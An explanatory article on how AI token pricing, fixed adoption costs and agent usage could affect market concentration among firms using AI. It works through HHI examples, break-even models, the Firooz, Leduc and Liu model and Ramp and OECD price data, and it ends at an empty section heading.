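# AI token costs and market consolidation: whether paying for AI widens the gap between firms

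## What tokens cost and how that could concentrate a market

Most companies that use artificial intelligence buy it as a service from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and pay by usage or by the number of employees who use it. Spending varies widely. Among the US businesses in Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026), the median was $2,246 a month and the average was $140,842. Several commentators have argued that firms able to pay for AI will take customers from those that are not, until the market consolidates into fewer, larger firms. This argument concerns firms that use AI, such as law offices, shops and software houses, not the developers that sell it.

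### Tokens, seats and agents

A token is the unit of text that an AI model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of a word in English. Developers call running a trained model inference, as distinct from training, the long computation that creates the model. A business that pays for tokens is paying for inference.

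Sellers charge different rates for input tokens (the text a customer sends), output tokens (the text the model generates) and cached input (text the model has already processed once, usually at a steep discount). Many models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. The customer never sees these, but OpenAI bills them as output, so a two-line reply can cost more than its length suggests. Prices vary even more by model than by type of token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found input prices in March 2026 ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more for the same work, because some models use more tokens than others.

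Businesses pay for tokens through seats or metered pricing. A seat is one employee's subscription to an AI product at a fixed monthly price, usually with a limit on use. Under metered pricing, the seller bills for every token. Seats work well for chat, where a typical user goes through a fairly predictable amount of text, but badly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and checking results.

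Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Most of these were input tokens, because an agent sends the model its whole record so far at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record holds 60,000 tokens by step 30, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 930,000. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total. Discounts on cached input lower the cost, but when Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading the record was still the largest item at every stage of the work.

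Buyers also can't easily predict their bill, and they pay for failed runs too. Across four runs at the same problem, the most expensive cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, all of them guessed too low. This unpredictability is one reason sellers have been moving agents off flat subscriptions. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering the agent tool OpenClaw under its subscriptions and began billing that use by the token.

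### Costs that grow with use and costs that do not

Tokens are a variable cost for a firm, because spending on them rises with the amount of work it gives to AI. The firm also has fixed costs, which it must pay whatever its output, to start using AI well. These include training staff, reorganising work, securing data and connecting AI to its existing software. They aren't on any price list, but they may affect consolidation more than the price of tokens does.

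For the developer selling the tokens, training is the fixed cost and inference is the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, places the price of a token somewhere between that marginal cost and the return the buyer gets from it. Customers therefore pay for the developer's enormous training costs, if at all, through the price per token, and a two-person firm doesn't have to raise the money to train a model.

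In an invented example, a large insurance broker handles 500,000 policies a year and a small one handles 5,000. AI saves each broker $20 of labour per policy and uses $2 of tokens, but costs $250,000 to set up. Spread over a year's policies, the set-up costs the large broker 50 cents each, leaving it $17.50 ahead on every policy. The small broker's set-up cost is $50 per policy, so it would lose $32 on each and has no reason to adopt AI. The break-even point is 250,000 ÷ 18, or about 13,900 policies. If tokens were free, it would fall only to 12,500, and the small broker would still be shut out. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, has warned in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access, and the example supports him where fixed costs dominate.

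### Concentration, the HHI and markups

Concentration is the extent to which an industry's largest firms hold its sales. It is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The HHI ranges from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. According to the Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

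If ten translation agencies share a regional market equally, each has 10 percent and the HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Suppose one agency then takes up AI, cuts its prices and grows to 37 percent, while the other nine slip to 7 percent each. The HHI becomes 37² + 9 × 7² = 1,369 + 441 = 1,810, just over the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, though no agency has closed. If the leader then buys two of its rivals and keeps their customers, it holds 51 percent and the HHI rises by 1,134 points to 2,944. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department treats any change of more than 100 points as a significant increase. Because the index squares each firm's share, it responds far more to a leader's growth than to the disappearance of a small firm.

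A high HHI does not show that customers are worse off. To judge that, economists often look at the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost. If the leading agency charges $100 for a job that costs it $80, its markup is 1.25. If AI cuts that cost to $64 and the price stays the same, the markup rises to 1.56. If the agency lowers its price to $88, its markup is about 1.38, which is higher than before AI, yet its customers pay less and a rival with costs of $80 would earn only $8 above cost by matching the price. Concentration, markups and customers' gains can therefore all rise together. *Monopoly Myths* (2021), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that recent increases in concentration mostly came about in this way, through better performance rather than predatory conduct.

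### The argument for consolidation

The argument has four links:

1. AI raises the output of each worker who uses it.
2. Useful amounts of AI cost real money.
3. Some firms cannot pay that money or borrow it.
4. Those firms lose sales to the firms that can, and then they shrink, close or sell up.

Nilesh Jasani, who runs an investment firm in Singapore, made the most forceful case that token costs could concentrate a market in Asia Times in April 2026. He estimates that serious agent use costs $4,000 per developer per month, which is negligible for a large company but threatens the survival of a young one. In a law-school policy essay, *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) imagines a taqueria owner whose free chatbot cuts out after five exchanges, while her largest competitor uses AI to run its supply chain and undercut her. Both are opinion pieces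 that propose a mechanism, and each part of it depends on an assumption.

The first link holds only if the speed workers gain from AI reaches customers as lower prices, better work or quicker delivery, and if spending more on AI buys more of that speed. There is reason to doubt the second condition. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, an agent's most expensive attempts at a problem succeeded no more often than its moderately expensive ones, and the extra tokens often went on opening and editing the same files again. But when different models were compared, those that used more tokens generally solved more problems. Evans points out that some uses already run perfectly well on a small, old model that costs almost nothing. In a trade where most work is of that sort, a firm that spends more on AI gains little advantage over a smaller rival.

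The second link is most plausible in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber, the ride-hailing company, used up its annual AI budget in four months as its staff took up a coding agent, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, or $18,000 a year. But only heavy agent use leads to such sums, and Evans attributes the surge in demand in early 2026 essentially to software development alone. A plumbing firm that drafts its quotations with a chatbot has no comparable bill. For the link to hold across the economy, agents would have to become as useful in ordinary office work as they are in programming, and use as many tokens there.

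The expense of tokens alone does not establish the argument's third link. A firm that earns three dollars from every dollar of tokens can start with $100 and pay next month's larger bill out of this month's gain. Expense holds a firm back only if the return is late or uncertain, or if the firm has to spend a good deal before it gets anything useful. Borrowing may not help, because tokens cannot be stored or resold, as Du notes, and a bank would therefore have nothing to repossess from a firm that spent its loan on inference. Jasani argues that a giant can afford to fail with agents a hundred times before it finds what works, while a start-up "cannot afford to fail twice."

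Some firms may not use AI because they do not know how, rather than because of its cost. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that most Americans do not know what to do with the best AI even where it is free. The piece is about individuals, not firms, but if the same holds for small businesses, money is only part of what divides them from their larger competitors, and cheaper tokens would do little about the rest.

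The fourth link depends on the market. Customers have to be willing to switch, which they do more readily between online shops than between family doctors. The leader needs the capacity to serve them, and laggards must run out of cash before they catch up. Most important, the firms that gain have to be large already, or become so. In the translation example, suppose the leader has 37 percent of the market and a small agency that makes good use of AI takes ten points from it. The HHI falls from 1,810 to 1,410, so the market becomes less concentrated even though AI has moved a large share of sales from one firm to another.

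### Why an equal price need not favour size

If two firms pay the same price per token and need the same number of tokens per sale, AI adds the same amount to the cost of each sale, whatever their size. Per-seat pricing is also neutral, since a firm with ten times the staff buys ten times the seats. Jasani's claim that "Token pricing is not indifferent to scale" is therefore wrong if taken literally, and any advantage for large firms has to come from something other than being charged by the token or seat.

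Fixed costs are the obvious candidate, as the insurance brokers showed, and there is a precedent. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found a strong link between firms' spending on their own proprietary software and rising concentration in US industries, with the top four firms in each industry benefiting most. But the cost of adoption is not always the same for everyone. *The Innovation Tax*, a study of US banks, uses the formula

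C = c₀ + c₁·S^φ + c₂·Complexity

in which C is a bank's total cost of adopting AI, S its size, and c₀ the part that is the same for all banks. The second term covers work such as moving data and joining up systems. Divide everything by S to get the cost per unit of size. The first term then shrinks as a bank grows, which is the familiar advantage of scale. The second becomes c₁·S^(φ−1), which grows with size if φ is above one. The authors of *The Innovation Tax* (2026) hold that for large banks this second term dominates, because decades of growth and mergers have left them with old systems that do not fit together. A small firm with one modern accounting package might have the easier job.

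Token costs could also concentrate a market if large customers get better terms. They can negotiate volume discounts, and they may get served first when computing capacity is short. Jasani describes cloud companies that keep priority for their largest accounts and press smaller ones into multi-year contracts. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want a rule against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. Their main concern is developers that throttle the start-ups they compete with, but the same power over terms could give some firms an advantage in any market where rivals buy from the same seller. The minimum useful level of spending could also help larger firms, because it works like a fixed cost even though the firm pays it in tokens. If an agent needs $50,000 of trial and error before it handles claims reliably,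 a broker with more claims recovers that sooner. Large firms can also usually borrow more easily to cover any of these costs.

Even without special terms, large firms may benefit more from AI because they have more use for it. Using data on French firms, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found that demand for IT rises more than in proportion to a firm's output, and that falling IT prices can explain much of the change in concentration in France. The working-paper version suggests this is because IT helps with the organisational difficulties of being big. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* proposes a related mechanism: IT lets a company copy the routines of its best site to all the others, which is no help to a firm with one site. All of this evidence predates generative AI, and whether agents ease the problems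 of size as earlier software did is an open question. If they do, a price cut that is open to everyone would still help the largest firms most.

### The argument against consolidation

The opposing argument is that AI removes more fixed costs than it adds. A small company that needs a contract checked, a website built and an advertisement written has traditionally had to hire people or pay an agency's minimum fee. A large company has a department for each and spreads the salaries over thousands of customers. Tokens are sold in tiny amounts, so a firm that needs four hours of legal drafting a month can buy roughly that much. An expense that used to be fixed now grows with use, and the large company's advantage shrinks.

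Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) make this case for new businesses in *AI as "Co-founder"*. They argue that generative AI replaces the coding, marketing, legal and managerial staff a founder would otherwise need, which lowers the smallest scale at which a company can survive. They found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the parts of Chinese cities with a record of AI patents saw a surge in new firms, all of it among small ones. This fits their argument well, but the number of new firms is a weak guide to concentration, because a thousand newcomers that together hold one percent of a market barely change its HHI.

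Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls the two forces the concentration effect and the democratization effect, and says the outcome depends on which is stronger. He attributes the first mainly to the cost of developing advanced AI, which AI sellers bear. For firms that only use AI, the counterpart is the cost of adoption. He also cites a press report that Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees, was on course for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue, but he treats the company as an exception. The example is awkward for both sides because a company with so few employees can still have very large sales, and the HHI is based on sales.

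## A model of which firms adopt AI and what happens to concentration

Suppose AI can assist with work that costs a firm half its revenue. It cuts the cost of that work by 10 percent, and the tokens cost 2 percent of what the firm originally spent on the work. The firm then saves 5 percent of its revenue and spends 1 percent on tokens, for a net gain of 4 percent. Adoption also has a fixed cost of $150,000 a year, so the firm gains from AI only if its annual revenue is above $3.75 million.

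The general formula is

R* = F ÷ [a × (g − t)]

where R* is the break-even revenue, F the fixed cost of adoption, a the share of revenue that goes on work AI can assist with, g the fraction of that cost AI saves, and t the fraction that goes on tokens.

If the price of tokens halves, t falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the break-even revenue falls to $3.33 million. If token prices stay the same but the fixed cost drops to $30,000, perhaps because a software company sells a package that needs little setup, the break-even revenue falls to $0.75 million. The table shows the annual profit from AI in each case.

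| Firm's revenue | Starting point | Token price halved | Fixed cost cut to $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3,850,000 | $4,350,000 | $3,970,000 |
| $10 million | $250,000 | $300,000 | $370,000 |
| $3.5 million | does not adopt | $7,500 | $110,000 |
| $1 million | does not adopt | does not adopt | $10,000 |

Halving the token price saves the largest firm $500,000 a year. It leads only firms with revenues between $3.33 million and $3.75 million to adopt AI, and it leaves the firm with $1 million in revenue further behind because its competitors' costs have fallen again while its own have not. Cutting the fixed cost saves every firm that already used AI $120,000, which is 0.12 percent of revenue for the largest. The firm with $3.5 million in revenue gains 3 percent of revenue, and AI also becomes profitable for thousands of small businesses.

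The price of tokens has little effect on the break-even while the token bill is small relative to the saving, but a large effect once the two are close. If firms switch from chatbots to agents, for example, and tokens come to 8 percent of the cost of the work while the saving stays at 10 percent, the net gain shrinks to 1 percent of revenue and the break-even rises to $15 million.

Technology can also turn fixed costs into variable ones. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, describes research by Rebekah Dix and coauthors in which cloud computing did this for computing equipment. It still concludes that fixed costs drive firms' decisions to automate.

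The example considers each firm in isolation. In a real market, adopters may cut their prices, and firms without AI then lose sales and fall further below the break-even point. If many firms adopt AI, their demand may also change its price. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) analyzes these effects together and is the most direct attempt to model how AI use affects concentration. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the paper in August 2026 as a draft marked incomplete.

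### How the model works

The model economy has a large, fixed number of firms, each making its own variety of a product. Firms differ in productivity, φ. A more productive firm gets more output from the same inputs, charges less and sells more, so it is larger.

Buyers respond less to the prices of large firms than to those of small ones. If q is a firm's output relative to total output in the economy, then

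price elasticity = σ × q^(−ε/σ)

markup = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

The price elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The authors take σ = 7.21 and ε = 1.73 from earlier estimates. With these values, a firm with a relative output of 1 faces an elasticity of 7.2 and charges a markup of 1.16. A firm four times as large faces an elasticity of 5.2 and charges a markup of 1.24, while a firm a quarter as large as the first faces an elasticity of 10.1 and charges a markup of 1.11.

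These formulas also determine how much of a cost saving reaches customers. When a firm's costs fall, it lowers its price and grows, but as it grows, its customers become less sensitive to price and its markup gradually rises. With the paper's parameter values, a firm with a relative output of 1 passes on about 78 percent of a small cost reduction and keeps the rest.

Firms that use AI produce according to

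y = φ × [α × X^((η−1)/η) + (1 − α) × u^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1))

Here y is output, u is labour without AI skills, and X is a bundle of AI and workers who know how to use it. In the main version X = A^0.3 × s^0.7, where A is the amount of AI and s the amount of skilled labour, so 30 percent of spending on the bundle goes to AI and 70 percent to people. The parameter α sets how much the bundle contributes, and η sets how easily the bundle can replace other labour. A firm without AI uses only u, so its output is φ × (1 − α)^(η/(η−1)) × u.

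In both cases marginal cost is inversely proportional to φ, so AI lowers marginal cost by the same percentage in every firm that adopts it, whatever its size, and all adopters spend the same amount on AI per employee. Larger firms' only advantage in using AI is that they can pay the fixed cost more easily.

That cost enters through the adoption rule:

profit = the larger of π_a(φ) − Ω × φ and π_n(φ)

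where π_a is a firm's profit with AI, π_n its profit without, and Ω × φ the fixed cost. The fixed cost is higher for more productive firms, but the benefit grows much faster. By the formulas above, leaving out a firm's income from selling data, a firm 10 percent more productive than one with a relative output of 1 has about 54 percent more revenue, while its fixed cost is only 10 percent higher. There is therefore a threshold, φ*, above which firms adopt and below which they do not. It corresponds to the $3.75 million in the invented example, except that it moves when other firms change what they do. A firm that crosses it takes on more staff, produces more and raises its markup, all in one jump.

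The price of AI comes from a separate group of firms that produce it from energy and data. Each sells a slightly different product and charges

p = κ ÷ (κ − 1) × marginal cost

With κ = 3, the price p of each AI product is 50 percent above marginal cost. New AI producers enter until their profits just cover the cost of entry. Buyers use a mixture of all the products, and the price of the mixture is p divided by the square root of the number of producers. Four times as many producers would therefore halve that price if their costs stayed the same. Energy is in fixed supply, so a surge in demand for AI raises the price of energy and then of AI. Data is a by-product of making goods, and every firm sells its data to the AI producers.

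All adopters in the model pay the same price for AI, so it leaves out the preferential terms that Jasani, Ramzanali and Wheeler worry about. Any tendency towards concentration in the model comes from the fixed cost.

### Why concentration rises and then falls

In a hypothetical market, one firm sells 40 units and six sell 10 each, so the HHI is 2,200. If AI lets a firm sell 1.5 times as much as it otherwise would and only the leader adopts it, the leader sells 60 of 120 units, or 50 percent, and the HHI rises to 2,917. Tokens then become cheaper, the leader uses more of them, and its multiplier rises to 2. Its share reaches 57 percent and the HHI 3,571. Next, three of the small firms adopt AI and get the same multiplier, which lowers the leader's share to 47 percent and the HHI to 2,734. When the last three adopt, the shares and the HHI return to their starting values.

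Firooz and colleagues model two effects of cheaper AI: leading firms grow by using more of it (the AI-usage channel), and smaller firms gain by adopting it (the AI-adoption channel). While AI is expensive, a fall in price mainly helps the large firms that already use it, and few others start paying the fixed cost, so concentration rises. Once AI is cheap enough, each further fall leads many smaller firms to adopt it, and their gains outweigh those of the leaders, so concentration falls.

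A fall in the fixed cost works mostly through adoption, because firms that have already paid it have no reason to change what they do. Concentration still rises at first because the new adopters are large firms. The authors measure concentration by the top 10 percent of firms' share of sales. Larger firms adopt first, so until a tenth of firms have AI, every new adopter belongs to that group and adds to its share. Later adopters come from outside the group and take sales from it. The turning point therefore depends partly on the choice of the top 10 percent, although the authors also find a rise and fall when they use the top 1 percent. They put the peak at an adoption rate of about 15 percent for both cheaper AI and a lower fixed cost.

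Large firms also have more data, which might give them an advantage that smaller adopters could never match. The authors test this by letting firms in the model improve their AI with their own data. Larger firms then get a larger percentage cut in costs, much as Lashkari and colleagues found for IT in France, but concentration still rises and then falls as adoption spreads.

When tokens get cheaper, adopters pass on only part of the saving, so the average markup, weighted by sales, keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. Customers would still gain from lower prices, as the translation agency's did. When the fixed cost falls instead, the average markup rises and then declines, because the smaller firms that gain sales charge lower markups.

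### How well the calibration supports a fall in concentration

Firooz and colleagues took some of the model's parameters from other studies and chose five more to make the model economy resemble the United States. They assumed that productivity across firms has a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the adoption threshold about 11 percent above the median firm's productivity. The table compares the model with the facts they tried to match.

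| Measure | US data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job adverts that ask for AI skills | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in the price of AI | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Share of firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of employees who work at those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

They measured the price of AI by the relative price of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, which they estimate was about 43 times lower in 2025 than in 2010. The share of AI jobs grew a little over fivefold in that time. Dividing the growth in jobs by the fall in price gives the 0.125 in the table, which they used to work out how readily firms replace labour with AI. But the price of a chip differs from the price of a token, and even more from the bill for an agent that rereads its own record at every step.

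The paper concludes that US concentration should fall as AI spreads, because the adoption rate of about 18 percent is already past the turning point of 15 percent. But adoption in the model economy is 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the peak, where the curve is flat, so a few more points of adoption would barely change concentration. Adoption would have to go well beyond today's rate for concentration to fall clearly. If the true peak were at 20 or 25 percent, the United States would still be on the rising side of the curve at 18 percent.

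The adoption rate depends on what counts as using AI. The 18 percent comes from a Census Bureau survey that asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used it at 23 percent of firms, while Firooz, Leduc and Liu mention some surveys of executives that give figures of 70 percent or more. A higher figure would not prove that the peak has passed, because Firooz, Leduc and Liu chose the fixed cost and the productivity of AI producers to match the adoption rate. A different rate would change the calibration and perhaps the peak.

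The model also makes firms much more alike in size than they are, because it assumes that only firms above a certain size adopt AI and still has to match the Census figures. Its adopters are the largest 15.2 percent of firms, yet they employ only a third of the workforce. Real US employment is far more concentrated in large firms. If adoption strictly followed size, the largest 18 percent of firms would employ many more than the 32 percent of workers in the Census figures, so many large firms were not using AI and many small ones were. The model therefore probably exaggerates how quickly new adopters could take sales from the leaders. In an industry whose leader is a thousand times the size of a typical rival, dozens of small adopters would barely reduce its share.

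The most serious gap for the question of token costs is that all adopters in the main version use AI with the same intensity. Actual spending is very uneven, and in Ramp's figures the average is more than 60 times the median. A shop that drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that runs thousands of agents would both count as adopters. If the largest firms use ten times as much AI per employee as the small ones and get real savings from it, differences in usage could keep widening the cost gap even after every firm has adopted AI.

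Firooz and colleagues also report that, in their regressions, the link between AI hiring and concentration across US industries faded after 2019. This is consistent with a hump-shaped pattern, but also with other explanations. They relate their result to work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing favoured large, data-rich firms, while better tools for processing raw data favoured small ones.

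### A subsidy for firms that use AI

Firms with high markups produce less than would be best for customers, and AI adopters have the highest markups. Firooz and colleagues therefore asked whether a government could raise welfare by subsidising adopters' revenue. In their model, welfare is highest with a subsidy of about 3 percent, which brings a gain worth 0.35 percent of consumption. If firms can also improve AI with their own data, the best subsidy is 4 percent and the gain is 0.4 percent.

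The subsidy encourages adopters to expand and draws in some new ones. Compared with no policy, it lowers the top tenth of firms' share of sales but raises the average markup. Above a rate of 3 percent, the smaller, less productive firms it draws in start to lower productivity. A tax on adopters' revenue reduces welfare, and a small tax raises concentration.

A subsidy on revenue is a blunt way to help small firms. In the invented example, a subsidy of 3 percent of revenue would raise the net gain from AI from 4 to 7 percent and cut the break-even revenue from $3.75 million to $2.14 million. But the firm with $100 million in revenue would collect $3 million a year for using AI, which it was doing anyway. The same money would cover the $120,000 cut in the fixed cost for 25 small firms. The paper does not test a subsidy for the fixed cost, and its 3 percent rate was chosen to maximise welfare,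 not to limit concentration. It also assumes that the government can raise the money without discouraging any work or investment, so the small gain may be overstated.

### Borrowing limits, spending races and closures

Firms in the model cannot go out of business or be bought by rivals. The number of goods producers is fixed, and a firm without AI has no overheads, so even as its sales shrink it earns a profit on whatever it still sells. Any firm that would profit from AI can also fund it immediately. The model compares one settled state of the economy with another and leaves out the years in between, when firms might run out of cash.

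A firm that could keep up with its competitors by borrowing to adopt AI may fall permanently behind if it can't get a loan. Suppose the fixed cost is a single payment of $450,000 that covers three years, instead of $150,000 a year. A firm with revenue of $5 million would gain $600,000 from AI over that time, so adopting is worthwhile. But its profit is only 4 percent of revenue, and no bank will lend against staff training and data work. A larger competitor that adopted immediately takes a tenth of the small firm's sales every year. The small firm saves $200,000, then $180,000, then $162,000, so it has enough after three years. By then its revenue has fallen to about $3.65 million, below the $3.75 million it needs to break even on AI.

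Limits like this mostly keep small firms from adopting AI, so they weaken the adoption channel without affecting the usage channel. Adding them to the model of Firooz, Leduc and Liu would probably make concentration peak higher and later.

In a spending race, what a firm gains from AI depends on how much its rivals spend. Suppose two firms compete for a market with $4 million of profit, and each firm's market share equals its share of their combined AI spending. If both can spend freely, each does best to spend $1 million, and they split the market evenly. Each keeps $1 million after paying for AI, half of what it would have had if both had spent almost nothing. If one firm can raise only $250,000, the other does best to spend $750,000, which gives it 75 percent of the market and a profit of $2.25 million, while its rival makes $750,000. In this model, the race wastes money but leaves market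 shares equal when both firms can spend freely, and it concentrates the market when one firm can't raise as much as the other.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms competing to replace workers with AI. Each automated task saves a firm s, the wage minus the cost of AI, but the industry loses ℓ in sales because the displaced worker spends less. With N firms sharing the market, the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each firm therefore automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k of its tasks, where k measures how hard the tasks are to integrate, although all the firms would earn more if each stopped at (s − ℓ) ÷ k. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and other income replaces 30 percent of lost wages. With very many competitors, firms then automate twice as much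 as would be best for them jointly.

If AI also raises output, each firm expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out because they all do it. The authors call this a Red Queen effect. The firms in their model are identical, so consolidation cannot happen in it, but the model does show why an industry's profits could fall while AI spending rises. Firms with little cash would presumably fail first. New firms might replace them, but their entry does not end the race to automate.

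Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation, the opposite of the San Francisco paper's policy conclusion. The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about how income is spent. In the San Francisco model, by Firooz, Leduc and Liu, one representative household receives all wages and profits and spends everything, so layoffs cannot shrink the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume in their main version that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. A government would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth before choosing between a subsidy and a tax.

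Paying for AI by use can also help small firms survive when demand shrinks, because their token costs fall along with their sales. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes firms that replace specialists with AI to lower the sales they need to break even in a market that other firms' layoffs have shrunk. Suppose a firm keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales after other costs and pays $600,000 for its team. It needs $1 million of sales to break even. If it keeps $150,000 of that payroll and spends 10 cents per dollar of sales on tokens, it needs only $300,000. At sales of $5 million, the firm earns slightly more with the full team ($2.4 million) than with AI ($2.35 million). At sales of $2 million, it earns $850,000 with AI and $600,000 with the team. So a firm that preferred its specialists when sales were high lets them go when sales fall, which takes more spending out of the local economy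 through lost wages and fees to a distant AI supplier.

Models that allow firms to close can reverse the order of events in the San Francisco paper. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, by Beraja and Buera, presents a general model of industries, not one specific to AI. In the model, many firms enter, then some grow through innovation while most leave, and the industry becomes concentrated. If markets that use AI follow this pattern, the surge of small new firms that Cai and colleagues found in China after the release of ChatGPT may be an early stage of consolidation instead of evidence against it. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same firms long enough to see how many survive and how sales are divided among them.

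A common explanation for why one firm does not take over everything is that large organisations are hard to run. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask what happens if AI removes that limit. Their model has free entry, firms that break even, and AI that any firm can copy at the same cost. It has no fixed cost of adoption, so AI can favour large firms only by changing how well big teams work. In their illustrative version, output per worker in a firm with m workers is highest when

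m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well the workers, human or AI, coordinate. With c at 0.75, the value they assign to most of the people in their example, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 17, at 0.97 about 57 and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Workers' competence does not appear in the formula. If AI agents become more capable but still coordinate badly, output rises at every firm size, and firms can get smaller because one manager with agents can do what once took a team. If the agents coordinate better, firms grow, and once c passes 1 the market can tip suddenly towards one giant firm made up mostly of AI. Market size then becomes the limit, and the firm shrinks again as fewer agents can produce everything customers want. The authors present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

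For now AI seems to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed on between 41 and 87 percent of tasks because of misalignment between agents, context lost in handovers and faulty checking. OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems also found it was still difficult to get them to divide the work productively.

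## Price data: cheaper tokens and larger bills

Firooz, Leduc and Liu used the price of chips as a proxy for the price of AI. Token prices have fallen too, but estimates of the fall range from almost nothing to a thousandfold. The estimates differ because some researchers track the price of the best models on sale, some the average price buyers pay, and some the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of ability.

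### The price of a fixed level of ability

The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles a quality-adjusted price index for language models. Its brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The OECD uses data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, to combine each model's test scores into one measure of quality and compare it with the model's price per token. The index can therefore fall when a new model matches an old one for less money, even if no seller has cut a price. Over the same period, the number of developers selling these models rose from 9 to 47.

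Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed the cheapest model at each level of ability, using prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many suppliers. Models as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in early 2023, became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. This is far more than the OECD's figure, partly because prices fell steeply in late 2023, before the OECD's starting date. The cheapest offer is also often an open model, whose files the developer publishes so any company with enough chips can run it and sell the tokens. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores.

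According to Du's price records, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and by February 2025 Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat GPT-4 on most tests, for $0.10.

As models of a given quality became cheaper, buyers moved to better models instead of paying less per token. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly level through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. But the typical token came from a much better model at the end of the year than at the start.

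### What businesses paid

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes an effective price, which is what its customers paid per million tokens across all the models they chose. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, this price peaked at $1.15 in March 2026 and had fallen 41 percent, to $0.68, by early September. Ramp's November letter, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), reported a further fall of 21 percent in a month.

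Prices fell less steadily than those figures suggest. Ramp's AI Index (2026) puts the combined price for OpenAI and Anthropic at $0.76 in the last full week of September, above the early September figure, and at $0.56 four weeks later. That is a fall of 27 percent rather than 21 percent, even though the two developers receive about 96 percent of the token spending in the data, so the size of the drop depends on how it is calculated. New models also temporarily raise the average. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's effective price jumped when it launched Fable 5 and OpenAI's jumped with Sol, and that both then drifted down.

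Ramp's figures on adoption and spending come from card and bill payments. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put the sample at more than 70,000 US businesses in June 2026, and it has since grown past 85,000. Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the line items on receipts and invoices, so it misses firms that use free chatbots and employees who pay for AI from personal accounts. The sample also excludes foreign firms and US firms that do not use Ramp. About 56 percent of the businesses in the sample paid for AI in September, three times the 18 percent in the Census Bureau survey that Firooz and colleagues used. Ramp blames surveys for part of that gap, but its customers are probably also more likely than other firms to use AI.

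The price series comes from a narrower group, the firms that use a Ramp product for tracking token spending. A small business with only a couple of chatbot subscriptions does not affect it. Ramp warns that this group does not represent all the AI spending it processes, though it considers the trends similar. Heavy users also dominate any average taken over tokens. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers, and most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

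### How an effective price falls without a price cut

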